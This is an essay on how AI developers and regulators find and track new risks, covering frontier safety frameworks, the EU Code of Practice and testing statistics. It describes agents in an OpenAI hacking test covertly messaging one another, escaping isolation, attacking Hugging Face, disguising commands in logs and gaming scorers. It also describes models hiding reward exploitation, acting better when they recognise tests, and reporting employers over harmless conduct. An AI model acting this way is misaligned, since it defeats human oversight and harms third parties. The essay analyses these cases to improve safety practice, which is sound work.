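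There is less public evidence that incidents change Google's list. The current framework commits Google to learning from monitoring and incidents after release, but Google attributes none of the changes it lists for version 3.1 to an incident. Incidents may still have influenced those changes, but outsiders can't check. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

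### When to reopen the list

A yearly review is too slow on its own. Google promises an earlier review if it has reason to doubt its framework is adequate, but a team needs more specific triggers.

| Event | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves nearly everything in a test | What harder ability does the threat require? | Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges |
| No model ever solves some of the tasks | Are the tasks broken, and what do models do when they get stuck? | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in one hacking test |
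| A result surprises the testers | Is the test faulty, or is the behaviour new? | Expert testers thought the sycophantic GPT-4o felt slightly off |
| An incident or near miss | Which step had nobody listed? | An agent reaches the internet from a computer that should be isolated |
| A new tool or form of deployment | Which harms have become possible? | A shopping agent gains the ability to message other agents |

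New tools are probably the easiest trigger to miss because the model stays the same. Google's conditions call for reassessing a later version of a model when its capabilities have grown and this could undermine the case for calling the risk acceptable. Connecting last year's model to a payment system meets neither condition, strictly read, but creates new ways to lose money.

Monitoring can also reveal that a test measures too little. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, imagine a model that writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. A developer who learned of this could start testing whether the code is readable as well as whether it runs.

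### What a clean result is worth

A test result should change how likely the team thinks a threat is, but by how much depends on how often the test misses things. If 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, the chance that any one of them has it is 10 per cent before testing. A test that detects the ability in 70 per cent of the models that have it, and gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of those that don't, will miss 30 dangerous models and correctly clear 855 others. Of the 885 models with a clean result, 30 are dangerous, or 3.4 per cent.

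In general, if $p$ is the starting probability, $s$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

| Test | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the ability 70% of the time | 3.4% | 61% |
| Detects it 30% of the time | 7.6% | 40% |
| No test | 10% | 10% |

When the weaker test finds nothing, the probability hardly changes. Where there is no test, it should stay at 10 per cent, although people easily forget this when they read a report full of passes. Suppose a list has 20 threats, each starting at 10 per cent, and the better test clears ten of them while nobody tests the rest. The team should expect 0.34 dangerous abilities among the ten it tested and 1 among the ten it didn't, so about three-quarters of the expected total is in the untested half.

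Repeating the test helps only if the second run could miss the problem for a different reason than the first. Two clean results would bring 10 per cent down to about 1 per cent if the errors were independent. If the model recognised the test both times, the second result would add no information.

Few teams know their detection rate, but they can estimate it by planting a problem and seeing who finds it. Early in 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong. Three succeeded. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

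### Finding threats that nobody listed

Those four teams were doing open-ended testing, which means exploring a model without a fixed list of behaviours to look for. This is the part of testing most likely to reveal new threats. At Google DeepMind, raters change their approach as a conversation goes on, so they can follow up an odd answer instead of moving to the next question on a fixed list.

People can have only so many conversations, so developers have begun to automate the work. In July 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent investigate the model with the hidden aim without human help. The agent found the aim in 13 per cent of single investigations, and pooling the findings of many raised this to 42 per cent. If the probability that a model has a hidden aim starts at 10 per cent, and the false-alarm rate is the same as before, a clean result from one investigation would lower that probability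 only to 9.2 per cent, and a clean pooled result would lower it to 6.4 per cent.

That October, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model plays the users and surroundings of another, and a third scores what happens. The company tried it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the scenario made clear that the conduct was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A committee would probably not have listed this behavior as a threat. It suggests that some models were responding to a scenario's resemblance to a scandal rather than to any harm, which is useful to know when deciding whether to let an agent send email.

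Petri is only partly open-ended, though. People write the starting instructions and choose what the judge scores, so a type of harm missing from both may go unnoticed. Its simulated offices can also look artificial to the model under test. An auditor that talks to one copy of a model for a short time is unlikely to find what hundreds of copies do together over several days. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann still listed fast, broad screening for unknown risks as a research priority.

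Developers can also find threats to add to the list by searching old records. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI searched millions of training and test records and found that certain kinds of cheating and unauthorised messaging between agents had been rising during training, a trend that an earlier search could have found.

### How test recognition became a threat of its own

In March 2024, an Anthropic employee shared a funny anecdote from a routine memory test of Claude 3 Opus. The testers had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked the model to find it. Claude found the sentence and added that it seemed so out of place that somebody might be running a test.

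A year later, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. They showed models 1,000 records of both kinds. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. That September, Anthropic researchers weakened the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent "this is a test", and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The model's good results had therefore depended partly on recognising the tests.

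When a model recognises a test, the test is less likely to detect dangerous behaviour. If the detection rate drops from 70 to 30 per cent, the probability that the model is dangerous despite a clean result more than doubles, but the score report looks the same.

Developers are now changing their tests in response, and some build them from records of real conversations, which should look less artificial. In April 2026, Google created a tracked level for models that understand their situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out their significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically reassesses the risk, including from using the model inside the company, and may add safeguards such as monitoring its written reasoning. Monitoring is sensible because it continues after testing ends, though a model that can detect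 tests may also learn to detect monitoring.

In July 2026, a large group of agents behaved far worse because they knew they were in a test. Before that, people had mostly worried that models would behave too well during tests.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI tested how well several models could hack, using computers it meant to isolate from the internet. It turned off some of the usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages in an internal service that supplied them with software. They then used that service to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,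 and that about 700 joined the attack.

Much of this was foreseeable, and people had foreseen some of it. OpenAI hasn't published the list of threats it used, so the table is based on the purpose of OpenAI's controls and on what other researchers had described.

| What happened | Had anyone foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Models cheated to get a better score | Yes. OpenAI had published an example a decade earlier, in which a boat in a racing game went round collecting targets instead of finishing |
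| Agents got out onto the internet | Yes, as a risk. OpenAI had restricted network access to prevent it, but the agents used flaws that nobody knew about |
| Agents worked together without permission | Partly. Shanghai AI Lab had tested for collusion in 2025, but on nothing like this scale |
| Staff saw a warning and let the run continue | Yes. Carlucci and colleagues describe a stop command that comes too late |
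| Impossible tasks drove agents to take greater risks | Apparently not, at least as a cause of real break-ins |
| Agents took on goals from one another | Apparently not by OpenAI, which has since begun training against it |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in a test called ExploitGym. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR explains that some of the tasks were broken because the flaw that an agent was told to use couldn't get it into the software. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI had given them no safe way to do so.

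The number of agents may matter most for future tests, because extra agents raise the odds of success just as extra attempts do. If one agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way past some barrier, a test of that agent alone will almost certainly show nothing. If 700 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.9 per cent, and the successful agent can then tell the others. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or follows a straight line. The seven-stage attack chain is linear, so tests based on it may underestimate a group of agents that share their partial successes.

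OpenAI's staff also had warnings. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, a team noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The leaders handling the outage hadn't understood that agents were communicating or why that mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reasonably focuses on these missed signals. If someone with the authority to act had added "agents message each other through shared services" to a list of threats in May, there would have been time to write a test.

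The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, while METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Most agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed a second check would look at how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents were stealing them, but if they were trying to fool a scorer, it would help more to reward them for reporting that a task is impossible.

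METR's account deserves particular weight because its team read the agents' reasoning and took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models. But METR had only three people on OpenAI's premises, for six days, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

They also found that in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, an agent had disguised some commands as different ones, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its own scorers and monitors use. Both claims may be true if they concern different records, but a team planning tests should keep "agents falsify their own logs" on its list of threats.

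### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in. It later built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks the computers around it during a test like ExploitGym. This tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That reduction benefits ChatGPT's users more than testers, who switch safeguards off on purpose.

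OpenAI now requires monitoring of the agents' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has tools and is at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the training or testing unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

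It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this sort of behaviour, so it's weaker evidence than it sounds. A better check would be to try the monitors on a kind of misbehaviour that their designers haven't seen. Before July, OpenAI had been monitoring many of its training runs, but not these tests. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and this looks like one of them.

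The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks outside investigators should establish which safeguards were on, whether copies of the model colluded, whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The question about other circumstances is especially useful for threat ideation because anything worse the model might have done can be added to the list of threats. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a team will have to update its list before the investigation is finished.

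### Learning from other people's incidents

Few teams will have an incident like this themselves, so they need to hear about other people's. The AI Incident Database has collected reports since 2020, mostly from the news, and the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before.

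That rise may reflect more harm from AI, more people using it, or more interest from journalists, and it's hard to tell which. Nobody knows how many times people used AI without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from the count. Celebrity deepfakes are also far more likely to make the news than a chatbot's bad advice to one farmer about a sick cow.

Near misses are the largest gap. Knowing about OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have helped other companies, but the public learned of it two months later, after the serious incident. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A database built from news stories can't include such events until a company discloses them.

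Medicine handles this better, as Weidinger and Raji's group point out. Manufacturers and health providers must report harmful side effects to regulators. Reports to an American database helped reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. Another database, for medical devices, contained failures linked to patients' race, and those reports informed guidelines on who should take part in trials. That is the whole loop, from an incident to a better test. (Vaccine reports don't prove that the vaccine caused the illness, so somebody still has to investigate them.)

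Aviation has a useful model for near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone. An AI version could accept a two-line note such as "our agent found a way to message other agents, and we don't yet know why". Monitoring Reddit posts could pick up some harms to users earlier, but it would not have revealed what was happening on OpenAI's test computers.

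### How the loop fails

After a dramatic incident, people tend to prepare for the same one again. OpenAI has some reason to do so, since other models will soon have similar abilities. But the company also warns that future incidents may not resemble this one, and staff who move to network security are no longer available to study other risks, such as those to lonely users. To avoid preparing only for a repeat, a team can write down every incident twice, once as it happened and once with the setting changed. For the Hugging Face case, the second version might involve hospital scheduling agents that pass notes through a shared calendar and start swapping patients' appointments. The team could also reserve a third of its time for threats that haven't produced an incident.

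Lists also grow because people are afraid to delete a threat that might later come true. Suppose a team of three adds three threats a month, removes none, and has a new model to test every month. If each threat takes two days to retest, after a year the team will have 36 threats and 72 days of work a month, which is more than three people can do. They will probably start doing every test badly. The conservation scans avoid this by publishing only 15 issues a year, so each new issue has to displace another. A safety team could give each entry an expiry date and move expired entries to an archive, with a note of what would justify restoring them.

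Removing a threat can still be a mistake, and companies disagree about which ones to drop. OpenAI took persuasion off its list of tracked severe risks in April 2025, and five months later Google added harmful manipulation to its own list.

Old tests stay in use partly because they are easy to run. A traditional language benchmark runs on a laptop in a few hours. Running HELM, a much broader set of tests from Stanford, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Weidinger and Raji's group complain that companies still use fixed benchmarks to justify releases. They cite a finding that by December 2023 fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

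An old test can be worth keeping because it allows comparisons over several years and may catch a problem that returns after a change in training. Once every model passes, though, it shouldn't count as coverage of a threat, and somebody should have to explain each year what result would still surprise them. The same person could also look at the tasks that no model has solved. Such tasks made up more than a fifth of ExploitGym, and OpenAI's agents spent days attacking other people's computers because of them.

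## What developers and regulators require

Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess the serious risks those models could pose. Elsewhere, developers look for new risks mostly because they have promised to, in documents they write and revise themselves.

### How binding the rules are

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk roughly means a risk that could spread widely and that comes from abilities matching or exceeding those of the best existing models. The Act doesn't specify how to search for a risk that nobody has described yet.

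The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of that detail, but it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A developer that hasn't, such as Meta, has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. Even for a company that has signed, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that it has obeyed the law.

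Developers had a year before enforcement began. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to a model or have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old, so it is unclear how the Commission would treat a developer that searched carelessly for risks but caused no harm.

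| Rule | Status | What it requires | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | EU law | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Fines or a recall |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | A structured search, scenarios and monitoring | It must show another way that it obeys the Act |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | State law | Publish a safety framework | Fines of up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework |
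| A company's own framework | A promise | Whatever the company has written | Bad publicity, unless a law also applies |

California's approach could discourage specific promises, because a company that promises to interview 50 outside experts a year breaks that promise if it interviews 40, but it can hardly break a promise to consult experts "as appropriate." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds a lot of this vaguer language and adds that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

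### What the Code asks developers to do

Commitment 2 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers finding systemic risks, and Commitment 3 covers analysing them. Developers must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must consider incidents, near misses and what they learn from monitoring their models. They must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and from its panel of independent scientists.

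The developer must list four risks as systemic whatever its search finds: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation. It decides which other risks count as systemic.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that many people will use for financial advice. In this invented example, it might work through the two commitments like this:

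1. **List the risk.** Staff write down that millions of people might get the same advice at once. The Code mentions economic security as an example of what could be at risk.
2. **Write a scenario.** A false rumour about a bank spreads one morning, and the model advises its users to sell the same investment fund.
3. **Gather information that doesn't depend on the model.** The Code suggests incident databases, literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with ordinary people, among other sources. The team surveys investors and finds that a third would follow the advice.
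4. **Evaluate the model.** Testers show the rumour to 1,000 copies of the model, and 900 recommend selling. They also do open-ended testing, which the Code requires.
5. **Model the risk.** The team traces the path from the rumour to a fall in prices. If 2 million people ask for advice, the model tells 1.8 million to sell, and 600,000 do. At €5,000 each, they sell €3 billion of the fund in a morning.
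6. **Estimate the probability and severity.** The team might write "1–5 per cent a year" and "losses of €1–10 billion". The Code also accepts words such as "moderate" or "critical".
7. **Monitor the model after release.** If two-thirds of users turn out to follow the advice, the sales double to €6 billion, and the team has to go back to step 5.

The doubling in step 7 would happen without any change in the model's test score. That is a good reason for the Code to require information from outside the model and to let developers repeat the steps in whatever order they need.

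AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes steps 5 and 6 as a major advance, because companies usually just compare test results with a capability threshold. For each risk with defined levels, or "tiers", the Code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions.

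### Gaps in the Code

Developers must complete the full process before they put a model on the market, and repeat it when circumstances change enough. In between, they run lighter tests at times they choose in advance. They also reassess their whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests the risks have become unacceptable.

This timetable suits harm that begins after release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so a search timed for the launch might have come too late. The near-miss rule could have helped, but only if somebody had recognised the agents' first messages as a near miss.

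The definition of systemic risk leaves another gap, because it covers only risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. GPT-4o's sycophancy probably wouldn't have qualified, since a much weaker model can flatter people too. But the Code tells developers to consider public mental health, and it counts a model's reach as a reason to take a risk more seriously. A conscientious developer could therefore include sycophancy, but one that wanted a short list of risks could argue for leaving it out.

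A developer can also skip outside evaluations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To claim this, it must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and that it can't reasonably foresee a materially different risk scenario. The second condition is easier to meet if the developer has done little to look for new risks.

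### How a new risk gets onto a company's list

OpenAI has published the most explicit entry test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an area of capability closely only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
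- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** people couldn't cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three areas currently meet the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table applies the criteria to four threats, and the answers are illustrative judgements, not OpenAI's.

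| Threat | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known pathogen with AI's help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trading agents set off a financial crash | Yes | Poorly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| A state uses chatbots to swing an election | Yes | Partly | Hard to say | Partly | Possibly |
| Millions of people become dependent on chatbots | Yes | Only over months or years | Possibly, in total | Largely | Mostly not |

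The "measurable" criterion causes the most trouble for anyone trying to anticipate risks. A new threat often has no test because nobody has worked on it, and a company is less likely to work on a threat it doesn't track. The criterion also favours tracking threats that a single model can carry out in an afternoon over those that involve many systems or take a year.

OpenAI partly addresses this by keeping a separate group of "Research Categories" for areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria, including long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards. This is sensible, provided somebody has the time and money to build the missing tests.

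The criterion "instantaneous or irremediable" mainly excludes slow harms that people can still correct. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company with limited staff should worry most about mistakes it can't undo, and some mistakes can be corrected quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. But slow harms can become hard to reverse while people are still debating whether they exist. For example, if a town closes its counselling service because residents prefer a chatbot, it can't quickly reopen it.

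The "net new" criterion uses 2021 as its baseline, so OpenAI can't excuse a dangerous ability by pointing out that last year's models had it too. However, according to The Decoder, the company may adjust its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as the adjustment doesn't increase the overall risk.

Google starts from threat models. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines the minimum capabilities each would require. Google added manipulation to its list through this process. Its tracked levels can also include less extreme risks, which OpenAI's high severity threshold would exclude.

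Anthropic relies less on fixed criteria for admitting new threats. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed capabilities the company needed to investigate before it could set a threshold, with cyber operations as the main example. In February 2026 it rebuilt the policy around safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Staff can presumably discuss a new threat in a report without first proving that it is measurable, and leave it out of the next report without formally removing it.

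At all three companies, employees decide what goes on the list. Outside experts can advise them but can't add an entry.

### Manipulation and the effect of the law

Persuasion is an example of how much the entry rules matter. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It planned to address them through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its models.

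European law has since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy EU and Californian rules, covers only the four categories of risk that the Code makes compulsory, although OpenAI describes a broad search that draws on its own research, academics, industry bodies and governments.

The governance framework also sets a much lower threshold for severity, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but the harm has to arise from a single incident. If an update contributed to the death of one in five million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, 100 people would die. That is twice the threshold, but because the deaths would be spread over many homes and several months, they might never count as an incident.

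OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It has defined three tiers of capability for each of the other categories but none for this one, and it argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This fits poorly with the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. (The published framework is a summary, so the version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include them.)

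OpenAI is probably right that a test before release can't reveal how a covert campaign will develop over six months. But Google's experiment with 610 people shows that a developer can measure part of the problem, and monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. Using both pre-release testing and monitoring would be better than using either alone.

### Changes after the summer of 2026

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said that more capable AI posed growing risks, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It doesn't appear to have published the new version, so for now the five criteria from April 2025 still apply.

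Most of the changes OpenAI has announced concern how it contains and monitors its models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring, now mandatory for the most capable training runs, increases the computing power they need by roughly 20 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of research projects had to stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

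OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. The company had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they shouldn't be able to reach.

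Those escape attempts are a kind of threat ideation, because they may expose a route that no engineer had listed. They only cover ways out of a computer system, though, so they won't identify risks involving lonely users or financial advice.

Earlier disclosure may do more to improve everyone's lists of risks. In September, the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI reported that OpenAI had adopted a framework for disclosing worrying behaviour before it had fully explained or fixed the cause. At the same time, OpenAI published six cases in which models had acted without permission, hidden errors or used online services in unauthorised ways. It warned that the cases don't show how common such behaviour is, but a rival can still use them to write six new tests without waiting for a complete explanation.

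### Grading the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compared the published frameworks of 12 companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement with each score.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best score on each criterion, combined |
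|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The right-hand column gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. Even that company would earn less than half the marks for identifying risks, so companies can't become good at identifying risks just by copying one another.

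Most companies scored near zero for commitments to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on familiar risks such as biological weapons and hacking, and didn't define a process for detecting emerging threats. The assessors also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. For example, OpenAI's staff were studying emotional reliance in 2025, although the company's framework didn't require it. The scoring also involves judgement, and Siméon Campos helped to produce both the scores and the standard, which comes from an earlier proposal by him and colleagues. These problems cast little doubt on the scores near zero, since anyone can check whether a document describes a search for unknown risks. A stronger reason for caution is that Anthropic and Google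 have both revised their frameworks since December.

Low scores may also reflect uncertainty about what good practice would be. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led review, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find unresolved problems in identifying the sources of risk and in working out the events and consequences that could follow. They ask whether each problem persists because experts disagree, because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or because people know what to do and haven't done it.

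Each kind of problem needs a different remedy. Nobody knows how many scenarios are enough for a model with hundreds of millions of users, so that needs research. Established safety standards start from a product's intended use, which makes them hard to apply to a chatbot that people use for homework, tax returns and coping with grief, so someone has to adapt them. Passing an early warning to someone with the authority to act on it requires no new science.

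Ziosi and colleagues add that a topic may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to identify more. Searching for unknown risks could easily be such a topic.

### Who should do the looking

Developers are best placed to spot new risks because they can study a model months before anyone else, know how they trained it, and hold the records of what users ask. Only OpenAI's staff could have noticed in May that its agents were leaving one another messages, and an outsider would have struggled to guess that thumbs-up ratings had become part of GPT-4o's training.

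Every risk a developer adds to its list creates work and may delay a release. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a team that evaluated ten risks one after another would need 200 working days, or most of a year. Even without any dishonesty, a tired committee can find the tenth risk less convincing than if it had considered that risk first.

People who do this work also depend on their employer's priorities. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, which is a problem in itself because the team's job is to spot catastrophic risks.

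Outsiders have no product launch to lose when the list of risks gets longer, but they usually get less access to the model, and get it later. The Code tries to reduce this disadvantage by requiring developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

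However, this access is for studying risks that the developer has already identified. An evaluator might discover other risks, but the Code provides no funding to look for them. If a developer searches for qualified evaluators before a release and can't appoint any, it may go ahead without them, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute does the testing and the Government Office for Science writes the scenarios. The institute can recruit leading technical staff, but it has no regulations to enforce. Its remit is also narrower than the Code's. Since 2025 it has concentrated on risks with security implications rather than on bias or freedom of speech.

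The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code doubted that it had the capacity to look ahead. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that urgent deadlines had left it "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit and wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

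The chairs drafted the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it, so a foresight unit would need few staff compared with the companies it watched. They also warned that the Act's threshold, which depends on the computing power used in training, might soon cover hundreds of models. If it did, the unit could spend its time on paperwork for models far from the frontier.

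A workable division of labor would let outsiders propose risks and require developers to respond to them. Developers already have to consider what the AI Office and its scientific panel send them, but the public sees at most a summary of the result. The Commission could use its new powers to ask each developer for the risks it considered and rejected, and a one-sentence reason for each. If five companies rejected the same risk because they couldn't measure it, the AI Office would know to commission a test for that risk next.
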